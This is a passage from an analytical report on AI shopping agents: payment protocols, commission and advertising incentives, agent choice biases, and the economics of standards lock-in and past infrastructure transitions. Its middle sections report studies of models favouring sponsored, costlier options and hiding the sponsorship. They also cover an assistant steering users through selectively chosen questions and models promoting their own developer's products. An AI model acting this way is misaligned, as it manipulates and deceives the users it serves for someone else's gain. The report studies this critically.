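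The companies that set these defaults also have an interest in them, because agents that run for hours without stopping are more useful and use more of the service that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects developers to build good controls because users want them, but warns that default spending limits could be too high and undo functions hard to find. Chan suggests that consumer protection agencies test new agents for user control, and auto mode is a specific feature they could examine. In its February study, Anthropic praised Claude's habit of stopping to ask when a task was unclear, and noted that on complex tasks Claude did this more often than users interrupted it. Auto mode now nudges Claude to keep working without asking such questions. That may suit a programmer who can test the result in the morning,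 but it is less suitable for an agent that sends emails or pays bills.

A better default for Maria than the $200 limit might be a weekly list of payments to approve, plus a separate question whenever a supplier is new or its bank details have changed. She would get only a handful of questions a week and could answer them without knowing anything about software. The separate question would also catch the most likely fraud, which the $200 limit would miss if the invoice were small enough. The developer would still have to decide what else should prompt a question, such as an olive oil bill 40% higher than last month's.

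## How do payments and fees steer what agents do?

Asking Maria for approval at the right moment can stop her agent from paying the wrong supplier, but she can only approve or refuse the options the agent brings her. Those options may depend on who earns money from the purchase. The companies that process the payment also have their own powers.

### Two ways to pay for a pump

The crudest way to let an agent pay is to give it a card number to type in at checkout. The shop then can't tell whether the cardholder wanted the purchase, and if the agent leaks the number, someone else could use it for other purchases. Newer designs instead give the agent a token that works for one purchase. These designs differ in who issues the token and what evidence of the user's wishes goes with it.

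One of them is the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. Say a user has saved a card in ChatGPT and picks a $40 dishwasher pump there. OpenAI's *Key concepts* explains that OpenAI prepares a one-time payment request with a maximum charge and an expiry time. The request goes to the shop's payment processor, the company that handles its card payments. The processor returns a token, OpenAI forwards it to the shop, and the shop takes the payment as it would for any other order. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* limits the token to a single use, so the shop can't charge it again.

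Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts more weight on proving what the user wanted. It also covers purchases made while the user is away. If the user asks for a pump that fits a certain dishwasher, for at most $50, as soon as one is in stock, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out roughly these steps:

1. The agent drafts two "open mandates", one limiting what it may buy and the other limiting the payment.
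2. A trusted surface, meaning a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows the mandates to the user, who signs them cryptographically.
3. When a pump comes into stock, the shop sends the agent a signed checkout with the item and the price. The agent signs "closed mandates" for that exact checkout, using a key that the open mandates name.
4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the user's limits and releases a payment credential.
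5. The shop checks the item against the user's limits, and its processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout before taking the money.

If the user is present, the trusted surface shows the final checkout and the user signs it directly. The checks must run in ordinary code because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. But the protocol also lets one company play several or all of the roles. If the agent's developer also holds the card and runs the approval screen, the user depends on that company to check its own agent.

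OpenAI has since added a third arrangement, ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched on November 13, 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The user approves each purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, and the card network then issues a substitute card number (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). The wallet works in a shop's existing checkout, so the shop doesn't need to adopt a new protocol.

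| | ACP | AP2, with the user away | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who records what the user wanted | OpenAI, from the user's choice on screen | The agent drafts it and the user signs it | OpenAI, when the user approves the order |
| Who holds the card details | OpenAI, which passes them to the shop's processor | The credential provider | The wallet; the agent and the shop get a substitute number |
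| Who can refuse | OpenAI, by not listing the shop; the shop; its processor | The credential provider, the card network, the shop or its processor | The user, each time; the shop or its fraud software |
| What happens if the agent picks the wrong thing | Returns are up to the shop | The signed records serve as evidence | Returns are up to the shop; card disputes cover some cases |

According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) website, a shop can decline any agent or any single order. OpenAI can also refuse a shop, which has to apply to have its products listed in ChatGPT even if it has adopted the protocol.

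None of these designs handles much shopping yet, as far as the published figures show. OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature that first used ACP, in March 2026 after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had gone live with it, according to Eco, a payments vendor. ACP continues, with a new stable version in April. AP2 reached version 0.2 the same month. It is designed to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for finding products and checking out. Only 26 sites had adopted that standard when Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, surveyed it in September. ChatGPT Wallet is open only to US subscribers on the Pro plan, and Pogorelec warns that shops' fraud software may still reject its purchases. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, because one probably won't emerge.

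### Who pays if the pump doesn't fit?

The hardest case is a working pump that arrives on time but is made for a different dishwasher. Under AP2, a lot depends on where the mistake happened. If the user's signed limits included the right part number and the shop accepted an order for another part, the records would show that the shop skipped a required check. But if the agent wrote down the wrong part number and the user signed without noticing, the order would pass every check. The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, which is the step where a language model is most likely to make a mistake.

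It also doesn't establish who pays. AP2 aims to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish liability, but it leaves the handling of disputes to others. ACP makes the seller the merchant of record, the business that sells the goods and takes the payment, so the buyer asks the shop for a refund on its usual terms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's protection for eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item. A working pump bought for the wrong machine is not defective, so the user probably bears the loss unless the shop takes returns.

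A returns policy will often be enough when an agent buys the wrong pump, but it won't help when the agent books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong weekend. Wagman (2026) gives the flight example in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* and argues that no rule currently decides who should bear the loss when the user authorised a purchase and the merchant delivered it, but the agent ignored the user's instructions. The loss could fall on the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment company. Wagman suggests settling this in advance, perhaps by asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

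That test would often assign the loss to the developer, since a user can't do much about a model that misreads a part number. It would be harder to apply to a vague request, and a developer who had to refund every disappointing purchase might start asking users to approve everything again. Wagman also doubts that the companies writing the protocols will solve this themselves, because each of them would rather the loss fell on someone else.

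### Where the agent's developer gets its money

Wrong purchases at least get noticed. A harder problem is an agent that buys something perfectly adequate for reasons the user wouldn't like.

Even a subscription, which the user pays for, gives the developer a reason to let the agent stop searching early, because under a flat monthly fee each extra search adds to the developer's computing bill without bringing in revenue. Charges for access create the same incentive. If shops billed agents for each request, as JPMorgan now bills intermediaries for bank data, a developer could save money by having its agent check only three shops, even if a fourth had the best price.

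A developer paid by commission earns more when its agent chooses expensive products or sellers that pay a larger share of each sale. If sellers pay for advertising instead, the developer gains from showing a product even to people who don't need it. Shops also sell advertising, which gives Amazon a financial stake in its dispute with Perplexity.

Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases at launch but has begun to show ads in ChatGPT. Wagman worries that once a platform earns money from merchants, its agent has a conflict of interest that the user cannot see.

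A shop's own agent has a further conflict of interest. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model a platform that earns commission on the two products it hosts but not on a third sold elsewhere. An agent that can reach the third product gives shoppers more choice but diverts sales from the platform. Amazon already faces this problem with its Shop Direct feature, which lists more than 100 million products from outside merchants. In the model, the AI design that earns the platform the most can leave both the platform and its customers worse off than without AI, because sellers change their prices in response.

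### Two pumps, two commissions

An agent might have to choose between two pumps that both fit, last ten years and cost $40. One maker pays the agent's developer a 3% commission, or $1.20, and the other pays 12%, or $4.80. If the agent picks the second pump, the user loses nothing, so it is hard to object to the choice.

The first maker does lose, though, and its obvious response is to offer 12% as well. It used to keep $38.80 from each sale, and to keep that much after a 12% commission, it has to charge $44.09. Its rival can then raise its price too. If both end up at $44.09, the buyer pays $4.09 more for the same pump. On the first maker's pump, the whole increase goes to the agent's developer. On the rival's, the developer gets 49 cents and the rival keeps $3.60. Competition between sellers would normally push the price down, but here they are competing by offering the developer a higher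 commission.

The harm is easier to see if the second pump costs $48 from the start. Its 12% commission is then $5.76, so choosing it earns the agent's developer an extra $4.56 and costs the user an extra $8. An agent that gave equal weight to the user's and the developer's money would buy the cheaper pump. It would choose the expensive one only if it valued a dollar of the user's money at less than 57 cents of the developer's. Researchers can test whether an agent does anything like this.

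### How agents choose when nobody has paid them

An agent can favour a product even when no commission is involved. Two models given the same page choose differently, and the same model may choose differently when the shop rearranges the products.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured both with a mock online shop called ACES, which showed agents pages of products such as toothpaste and mousepads. The researchers shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" at random. They then estimated how much each factor affected the agents' choices, using about 3,750 to 3,950 choices from each of three models.

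Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all preferred cheaper, better-rated products, but a product's position on the page also strongly affected their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 choosing, a seller who moved from the second row to the first could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise its price by only about 17%.

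Depending on the model, a "Sponsored" tag lowered a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, while the shop's own "Overall Pick" badge raised it to between 19.9% and 42.6%. The agents therefore favored products the shop endorsed, even though the shop might have its own reasons for endorsing them. A seller could still gain by buying an ad if the ad moved its product up the page.

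Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference, and the position bias persisted when the agent received a plain text list instead of a web page. Telling it to prioritise price weakened the badge's influence. A user's instructions can therefore reduce the effect of the shop's endorsements, but probably can't do much about the effect of its ordering.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, found a different ordering effect in a simulated market. Customers' agents could search for businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors, message the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when the search tool worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models also tended to accept the first offer that arrived. This made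 a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better product, so a restaurant in such a market would gain more from buying a faster server than from improving its food.

Newer work suggests that some of these biases depend on the setup. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five models with data on real shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents looked at more listings than people do, and a low rank reduced a listing's chance of inspection less than it does with human shoppers. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models ran at low reasoning effort, meaning they did less thinking before answering. Reasoning costs money, so a developer who charges a flat subscription and saves on reasoning may give more influence to whoever orders the list.

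*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found a much smaller position effect than ACES did. The first position was worth at most 3.2% of the price on models that were highly sensitive to price, 14% on GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% on two small models that were mostly insensitive to it. These estimates come from choices in which only price and position differed, whereas ratings and reviews also affected choices in ACES. This difference probably explains much of the gap.

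When prices were equal, though, every model picked the first option almost every time. The two $40 pumps are such a case. If the products are equally good, whoever orders the list largely decides which one the agent buys, and can sell the first position.

Updating the model can also change the result. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, who ran the ACES study, later tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The effect of position still differed between models, and the agents were still less likely to choose sponsored products and more likely to choose the shop's pick. The newest models may behave differently again, but they too favour some products over others. In September 2026 Latent Space reported that models asked to recommend a coding agent tended to name their own developer's product, with some exceptions, such as GPT models that recommended Claude. A developer benefits when its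 model recommends its own product, even if nobody paid for or intended this.

### When someone has paid

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested paid influence by asking 23 models to recommend one of two flights. One airline paid the booking company a commission, and the other's flight was almost half the price. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, suggested favouring the sponsored airlines but didn't require it. The researchers changed the sponsors at random so that a model's bias towards a particular airline wouldn't distort the result.

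Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

Wu and colleagues then told the models the user's wealth and the commission rate, which was 1%, 10% or 20%, and estimated how heavily each model weighed the user's interest against the company's. This is the same trade-off as in the $48 pump example, except that a given cost counts for less if the user is rich. Most models responded to the cost to the user. The commission rate had a less consistent effect, perhaps because many models already favoured the sponsor so often that they had little room to do so more. A vague instruction may therefore be enough to make a model favour sponsors, even if the developer doesn't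 tell it how much a sale earns.

In another test, the user asked for a specific flight that was not sponsored. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average the models did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. The researchers detected no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. An instruction to act only in the customer's interest helped with many models, but it made GPT-5.1 recommend the sponsored flight more often in most cases.

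These experiments used invented bookings and models that are now at least a year old. They show how easily a developer could sell an agent's recommendations, but they are not evidence that any particular company does.

### Does competition keep agents honest?

The optimistic view is that developers have too much to lose. Users who learn that an agent overcharges them can switch to another one, and journalists would report the overcharging. Wu's study found large differences between models, so users have alternatives. A developer might attract customers by promising to take no commission, and leave the selling to others. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) recommends a division of this kind, in which general assistants stay neutral and brands run separate sales agents that disclose their role.

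Users can also partly protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of Wu's study with this short request added, which cut the share of sponsored recommendations across ten open-source models from 46.9% to 1.0%.

But in that test, the list the model received already included the cheaper flight. A table can't help if the agent never checked the shop that sells the $40 pump, or checked it and left it out. The user gets a working pump for $48, has no reason to complain, and may well give the agent five stars.

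Sponsorship can steer an assistant even before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines an assistant that chooses its questions to favor a sponsor's product. If the sponsored pump is the quietest, the assistant asks how much the user minds noise and never asks about price. The user answers truthfully, and the recommendation follows from the answer. Someone reading the whole conversation would find nothing false in it. The study used simulated shoppers, so it shows that the method can work but not how often anyone uses it.

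Competition will probably do a decent job of punishing agents that buy dishwasher pumps that don't fit. It is much weaker against an agent that spends $8 too much, because someone with a broken dishwasher buys only one pump. To detect the overspending, they would have to do what researchers did and repeat the same request hundreds of times while changing the order of the products or the sponsor. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* proposes public dashboards that would report how each agent responds to position, price and endorsements, so that users could benefit from other people's tests. Such a dashboard could reveal that an agent favours whatever comes first on the page, but it would miss a commission deal that the developer applied only to real purchases.

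## Why do standards become hard to change?

If public tests showed that agents favour whatever a shop lists first, one remedy would be for shops to tell agents which sellers had paid for their position. But if ten thousand shops and a dozen agents already exchanged product lists in a format with no field for that information, someone would first have to persuade them all to change the format, which could take years.

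A format like this is a standard, a specification that many parties follow so that their products work together. Users sometimes stay with a standard even if they would prefer another, because switching would take too much money or effort. Economists call this lock-in, and they have argued since the 1980s about how often it happens and whether it does much harm.

### Four reasons to stay

A shop might keep the old format because everyone else uses it. A better format is of little use to the shop if no agent can read it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes products, such as the telephone, that become more valuable to each user as more people use them. This network effect can also be indirect, as when a popular type of computer attracts more software.

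The shop would face switching costs even if every agent could already read the new format, because it would have to rewrite and test its software and risk losing orders if something broke. Railways had both problems. *Path Dependence*, an entry in EH.net's encyclopedia of economic history, explains that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it. A railway that changed gauge had to re-lay its track, and it lost its through trains unless its neighbours changed too.

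Complementary products and skills also make it hard for the shop to switch formats. Programmers have written tools for the old format, consultants have learned it, and the shop's own staff know what its error messages mean. Much of this loses its value if the shop switches, although the shop paid for only a small part of it.

Lastly, some organisations may profit from keeping a standard as it is. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) argue in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that firms often profit more from competing with incompatible products than from making their products work together, even when incompatibility is inefficient. This is especially true of dominant firms with a large installed base, meaning the users, software and equipment already committed to a standard. Similarly, a shop that sells the top places in its product lists may be reluctant to add a field that labels them as paid.

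These causes call for different remedies. A program that translates between two formats weakens the network effect, because a shop can switch formats and still communicate with agents that use the old one. A subsidy can cover the cost of rewriting software or retraining staff. Neither does much about a company that earns money from the old format and can influence whether it changes.

### How a small lead becomes decisive

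Rival standards often compete fiercely before the market "tips" to one of them, as Farrell and Klemperer put it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur modeled how chance could decide which one. The model became famous through a 1989 article.

Suppose shops are choosing between two protocols, A and B, for taking orders from agents. Half prefer A and half prefer B, each by 10 units of value. Every shop that adopts a protocol makes it worth 2 units more to each shop that chooses later. The shops choose one at a time in random order, and each picks the protocol that is worth more to it at that moment.

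The first few shops pick their favourite. If A gets ahead by five shops, its network advantage is 2 × 5 = 10 units, which exactly cancels the preference of a shop that likes B. We assume that such a shop still picks B. At a lead of six, A's advantage is 12 units, so every later shop chooses A, even if it prefers B, and the lead keeps growing.

Until one protocol leads by six, each new shop moves the lead by one, like a running count of heads minus tails in coin tosses. On average, it takes 6 × 6 = 36 shops for either protocol to build a lead of six, but about one time in 32, the first six shops all prefer the same protocol and the contest ends there. Someone who knew how many shops preferred each protocol could predict that one protocol would take the market, but not which one.

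After the lead reaches six, another hundred shops bring it to 106. The table shows how much B would have to improve at each stage to win the next shop.

| A's lead | A's network advantage | Improvement B needs to win a shop that prefers B | Improvement B needs to win a shop that prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | More than 10 |
| 3 | 6 | None | More than 16 |
| 6 | 12 | More than 2 | More than 22 |
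| 26 | 52 | More than 42 | More than 62 |
| 106 | 212 | More than 202 | More than 222 |

At a lead of 106, B must improve by more than 202 units to win even the shops that originally preferred it. That is about twenty times the size of their original preference.

Winning the market for B is therefore far cheaper early on. At the start, B's backers could win the whole market by getting the first six shops to choose it. This would cost them at most about 30 units (10 for the first shop, 8 for the second, and so on), and less if some of those shops already preferred B. Once A leads by 106, they would have to win the next 112 shops in a row, at a total cost of roughly 11,400 units. Arthur advises governments that favour a technology to support it at the outset, because small subsidies achieve nothing later. However, people know least at the outset about which technology deserves support.

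The model explains why a standard is hard to leave, but it doesn't show that A is a bad outcome or that anyone should want to leave it. A shop that prefers B gives up 10 units by choosing A but gains a network advantage of 212. If the market had split evenly, every shop would use its favourite protocol but have only about half as many partners.

### What the model takes for granted

The most important assumption is that the hundredth adopter of a standard adds as much to the network's value as the first. This is doubtful for many standards. A shop gains a lot from a protocol that reaches the three most popular agents, but probably gains very little more if the protocol also reaches the fortieth.

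Suppose instead that a protocol's network benefit stops growing at 100 units, once it has 50 adopters. A new rival with no users must then be better by more than 90 units to win a shop that prefers it, whether the leader has 106 users or 10,000. If the rival's backers pay such shops to join, the payments shrink as the rival grows and total a little over 2,000 units. After 45 shops have joined, others that prefer the rival will choose it without payment. Both protocols can then survive, and Arthur accepts that technologies can share a market once their benefits level off.

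The model also assumes that each shop must choose as soon as it arrives, never switches, and ignores what later shops will do. It further assumes that nobody owns either protocol, so nobody can cut its price to attract the first users. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, object to the assumptions about foresight and ownership, using a numerical example of Arthur's in which all users have the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adopters. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. With 100 earlier adopters, A would be worth 20 and B would be worth 34, but each newcomer picks A because B has no earlier adopters.

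Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if somebody owned B, the owner would pay people to start using it. On Arthur's figures, this would be cheap. If B's value rises evenly with each new user, the owner must pay the first user 6, the second 5.70, and so on, for a total of 63. After twenty users, B is worth as much to the next user as A is to its first, and can compete without further payments. Users who expected a hundred others to join might also choose B without payment, or agree among themselves to do so.

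Paying the first users of a better technology works well when somebody owns it, because the owner can charge later users. It works less well for an open protocol, where whoever paid the first users could not charge the later ones. A company might still pay if it wanted to sell something else that uses the protocol. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that a firm could develop a version it can own. That might get a better protocol started, but it would also give one company the power to set the rules for everyone who adopted it.

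Arthur thought that the most common real cases did not follow the model. People adopt a technology for sound reasons, conditions change, and by then users and the surrounding equipment have adapted to it, so it can be hard to replace even if chance played no part in its adoption. For example, a payment protocol might suit agents that ask their user to approve each purchase, but suit them badly once they start buying things while the user is asleep.

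### Waiting for somebody else to move

The adopters in Arthur's model look only at what others have already chosen. In papers from 1985 and 1986, the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found that users who think ahead can also get stuck with a standard.

In a simple example, two large shops use an old protocol that is worth 10 to each of them. A new one would be worth 14 to each if both moved. If only one moved, it would get 4 and the other would get 6. In the first model of the 1985 paper, users decide in turn and know each other's preferences, so both shops move. The first moves because it knows the second will then have to choose between 14 and 6, and will follow. The same reasoning works for any number of users, starting from the last one and going backwards, as long as each of them is better off when everybody moves.

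Now suppose the first shop thinks there is only a 50% chance that the second wants the new protocol. Moving would give it 9 on average, halfway between 14 and 4, while staying gives it 10, so it stays. If the second shop reasons the same way, each misses a gain of 4. On these figures, a shop should move only if it is more than 60% sure that the other will move too. In practice it would want to be surer than that, because a shop that waits can always follow later. Farrell and Saloner call this failure to move excess inertia. Talking can solve the problem if both shops want the new protocol, but it helps much less if one would rather stay.

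The 1986 paper adds an installed base and lets new users arrive over time, so not everybody can move at once. The first users to join the new standard have few partners for a while, and they bear most of the burden of incompatibility, while later users join a large network. Knowing everyone's preferences doesn't remove this burden. Even if the first users are certain that others will follow, they may not want to wait for them.

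A market can also move to a new standard too quickly, because new users who choose it have no reason to consider the people still on the old one, whose network stops growing. Farrell and Saloner call this excess momentum. For example, if the big agents all dropped an old shopping protocol, small shops that could not afford to update would lose orders. Farrell and Saloner also found that an established firm can keep a rival out permanently with a temporary price cut, and that announcing a product early can affect which standard wins. Neither tactic always harms users overall.

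### The typewriter keyboard

Arthur left open how much of the real economy behaves like the model, and most arguments about that discuss the typewriter. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early machine to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and completed the layout. The top row contained all the letters of "type writer", so salesmen could impress customers by typing it quickly.

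QWERTY's early lead was tiny, with little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States by the start of the 1880s. Competitors soon found ways to avoid jamming without QWERTY, and some sold an "Ideal" keyboard whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

David thinks touch typing made QWERTY the standard. Touch typing developed in the late 1880s on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers bought the machines that typists already knew, and typists learned the layout that most employers had. By then a manufacturer could change its keyboard cheaply, but retraining a typist was expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option.

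David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". His main evidence concerned a keyboard that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that typists who switched to it worked so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. Their 1998 article traces most of the claims for Dvorak's layout to his own writings. It also reports that a Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak supervised the Navy study, which they consider rigged. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further, finding that QWERTY and its national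 variants were efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) accuses the sceptics of getting the history wrong and arguing in a circle. One sceptic had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists would not switch if a better keyboard existed. David objects that this argument rules out market failure by assuming that somebody would always profit from correcting it. What is profitable for one company, given what everyone else is doing, may not be best for everyone. David also asks why only those who doubt the market should have to produce evidence.

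David's general logic is right, but the sceptic's question about this keyboard is fair. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, an employer would have gained from it even if no other company switched and every typist left after a year. David's argument applies better to standards whose benefits depend on other people switching too. The keyboard therefore shows well how a standard spreads and lasts, but it is a poor example of a harmful standard.

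Other popular examples are also disputed. Arthur and David both mention Britain's undersized railway wagons, but Liebowitz and Margolis cite later research which found that small coal wagons suited British conditions. They also point out that Sony's Betamax video format lost to VHS despite a two-year head start. Early Betamax tapes held only an hour, too short for a film, while VHS soon offered four. Broadcasters, who rarely exchanged tapes with households, settled on the Beta format because it was better for editing. So an early lead isn't always decisive, and two standards can coexist if their users rarely deal with each other.

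### When is lock-in harmful?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis use the term path dependence for the influence of past choices on present ones, and distinguish three degrees of it.

In the first degree, a choice lasts but does no harm. Arthur mentions a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral whose hands turned anticlockwise. Clocks of that kind disappeared after about 1550, and nobody seems worse off for it. In the second degree, a choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known at the time. In the third degree, the choice is a mistake that people could have avoided or could still correct, because they know of a better option and a feasible way to reach it that is worth the cost.

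A payment protocol with no field for a spending limit could fall under any of these degrees. If shops never need to know the limit, leaving the field out does no harm, and the choice belongs to the first degree. If the designers reasonably expected users to approve every purchase, it belongs to the second. If they knew that agents would soon buy things unattended and could have added the field with little effort, it belongs to the third.

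Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third degree as a market failure. They argue that anyone who calls a standard harmful lock-in must show that a better option existed, that people could have known about it, and that it was worth the cost of moving. People often leave out the last condition. Suppose a new protocol would save each shop $500 a year for five years, but moving would cost $2,000 for new software and $1,000 for running both protocols during the transition. Each shop would spend $3,000 to save $2,500, so keeping the old protocol would be sensible even if everyone knew it was worse. If the saving were $1,000 a year, moving would be worthwhile, and a failure to move would need some other explanation.

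Whether a standard is worth changing can vary over time. Nobody is to blame for an unforeseeable mistake, but it may still be worth correcting ten years later, when people understand it better or new software makes switching easier. Whether the designers should have known better is useful for judging them, but the decision to change the standard should depend only on whether the benefits outweigh the remaining drawbacks.

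David's *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) rejects Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees of path dependence as of limited use to historians and misleading for policy. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a cost. If consumers stay with an inferior standard because getting them all to agree would be too expensive, Liebowitz and Margolis treat that expense like any other and conclude that switching isn't worth it. But the expense may fall a great deal if a trade association sets a date for everyone to switch or a regulator requires it, so switching can become worthwhile once someone organises it.

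### When somebody can refuse the change

The question of cost becomes harder when an organisation gains power from the existing design. Suppose a platform earns $30 million a year because its interface lets it control which products agents see. A different interface would cost $5 million to build and would be worth $3 a year to each of the platform's 20 million users, or $60 million a year in total. Even after subtracting the cost of building it, the users would gain much more than the platform would lose.

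Users could pay the platform $40 million a year to accept the change and still be better off, but nobody is going to collect $2 a year from each of 20 million people, many of whom don't know that the interface affects them. Even if somebody did, the platform could agree to give up its control and then recover it another way in the next version. The platform also has $30 million a year to lose, enough to pay for many lawyers and engineers to argue against the change, while each user has $3 at stake.

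Liebowitz and Margolis think that markets rarely, if ever, get locked into an inferior technology, because somebody can usually profit by moving people to a better one. They are less confident about political and social institutions, where those who would benefit from a change may have no enforceable way to pay the people in control to accept it. Their examples are slavery and despotic governments, and a software company has nothing like that kind of power over anyone. But the people affected by authority over agents also can't normally buy it, whether it is a protocol author's power to decide what a message can contain or a shop's power to refuse an agent.

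A change that is expensive is therefore different from one that somebody is refusing. The $5 million for building the new interface is an ordinary cost, but the platform's $30 million is mostly money it would stop earning from its control over other people's choices. An economist who counted the platform's refusal as another cost of moving would have to conclude that the existing interface was best, however much it cost users.

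An organisation that profits from a design may also have good reasons to keep it, such as the banks' security concerns about sharing customers' data. Powerful organisations don't always resist change, either. JPMorgan, for example, was happy to replace Plaid's screen scraping with an interface that the bank controlled. If that case is typical, standards will be easiest to change in ways that give more power to those who already have it.

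### Which parts of agent infrastructure would be hardest to replace?

Chan and colleagues warn that agent infrastructure could be difficult to reverse once it is widely adopted. They also discuss which kinds need wide adoption to be useful. A protocol for communication between agents is useful only if both sides use it, and an agent's ID is useful only if others recognise it. These kinds have strong network effects, so they will probably be hard to start and to replace. But an oversight layer that holds orders above $50 works for its user even if nobody else has one, and the user can replace it quickly if another one works with the same agent.

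Chan and colleagues group rollbacks with oversight layers, which is only partly right. A company can restore its own files without help, but cancelling an order depends on the shop, and a standard cancellation message is useful only if many shops accept it. They also expect infrastructure to be harder to adopt between organisations than within one. Replacing it should be harder for the same reason. A manager can order a whole company to change its internal protocol, but nobody can order every shop on the internet to do so.

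Some safety measures need network effects to work. Chan and colleagues suggest certifying agents and warning others not to deal with those that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without a secure connection. Each shop that turns away uncertified agents gives developers another reason to get the certificate. But if the certificate proves to test for the wrong things, a developer who switches to a better one will lose access to those shops until they recognise the new one too. The organisation that issues the old certificate will probably be slow to help with the change, since its fees and its influence over which agents are admitted depend on shops continuing to require it.

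## What did it take to reverse earlier infrastructure choices?

People have replaced widely used standards before. One replacement took little more than a year once somebody set a deadline, and others are still incomplete after three decades. The six cases below come from computing and payments. In each, an early design gave somebody authority, and people later found a serious fault in the design.

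### A deadline for 200 computers

The ARPANET, the US research network that preceded the internet, began operating in 1969. The Defense Department paid for it and decided who could join. The network's computers exchanged data through a protocol called NCP, which worked well on the ARPANET but was inadequate for the radio and satellite networks that the department's research agency then started building. Work on a replacement began in 1973 and produced TCP/IP, which the internet still uses.

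*NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) required every organisation on the ARPANET to start converting its computers from NCP to TCP/IP by January 1, 1982, and to finish by January 1, 1983, when NCP would go out of service. The Defense Department had already adopted TCP/IP for all its networks of this kind, so organisations had little reason to resist.

The two protocols could not communicate directly. During the changeover, a few relay computers that ran both would pass along mail, files and remote logins. Postel worried about overloading them, and estimated the risk by multiplying the number of computers that had only NCP by the number that had only TCP/IP. For January 1982 the result was 178 × 2 = 356. An even split of the 200 computers would have given 100 × 100 = 10,000. Postel expected most of them to run both protocols for a while, so the highest figure in the plan was 3,825, in September,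 though he called these numbers "rather speculative". Mail got special attention because people used it more than any other service, as Cerf had noted a year before Postel's plan in *Comments on NCP/TCP mail service transition strategy* (1980).

The network's managers switched NCP off for short periods during 1982 to show that they would go through with the change. Some computers still weren't ready on January 1, 1983, and the last ones took several more months. Even so, the network had changed its basic protocol about fourteen months after Postel's plan. The change was easier because there were only about 200 computers, and the people who ran them mostly depended on one department for access and often for funding.

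### Email from any address

Postel's plan also required the ARPANET's computers to adopt a new mail protocol, SMTP. The fastest of the six changes therefore helped spread a design that has been among the slowest to fix. SMTP lets the sender's software give any address as the source of a message, much as anyone can write any return address on an envelope. This simple design made it easy to pass mail between different machines at a time when most administrators knew each other. It also let senders decide whose name appeared on a message, and recipients had no standard way to check it. Spammers were exploiting this by the 1990s, and a 2001 revision of the standard acknowledged that even fairly casual users could forge a message.

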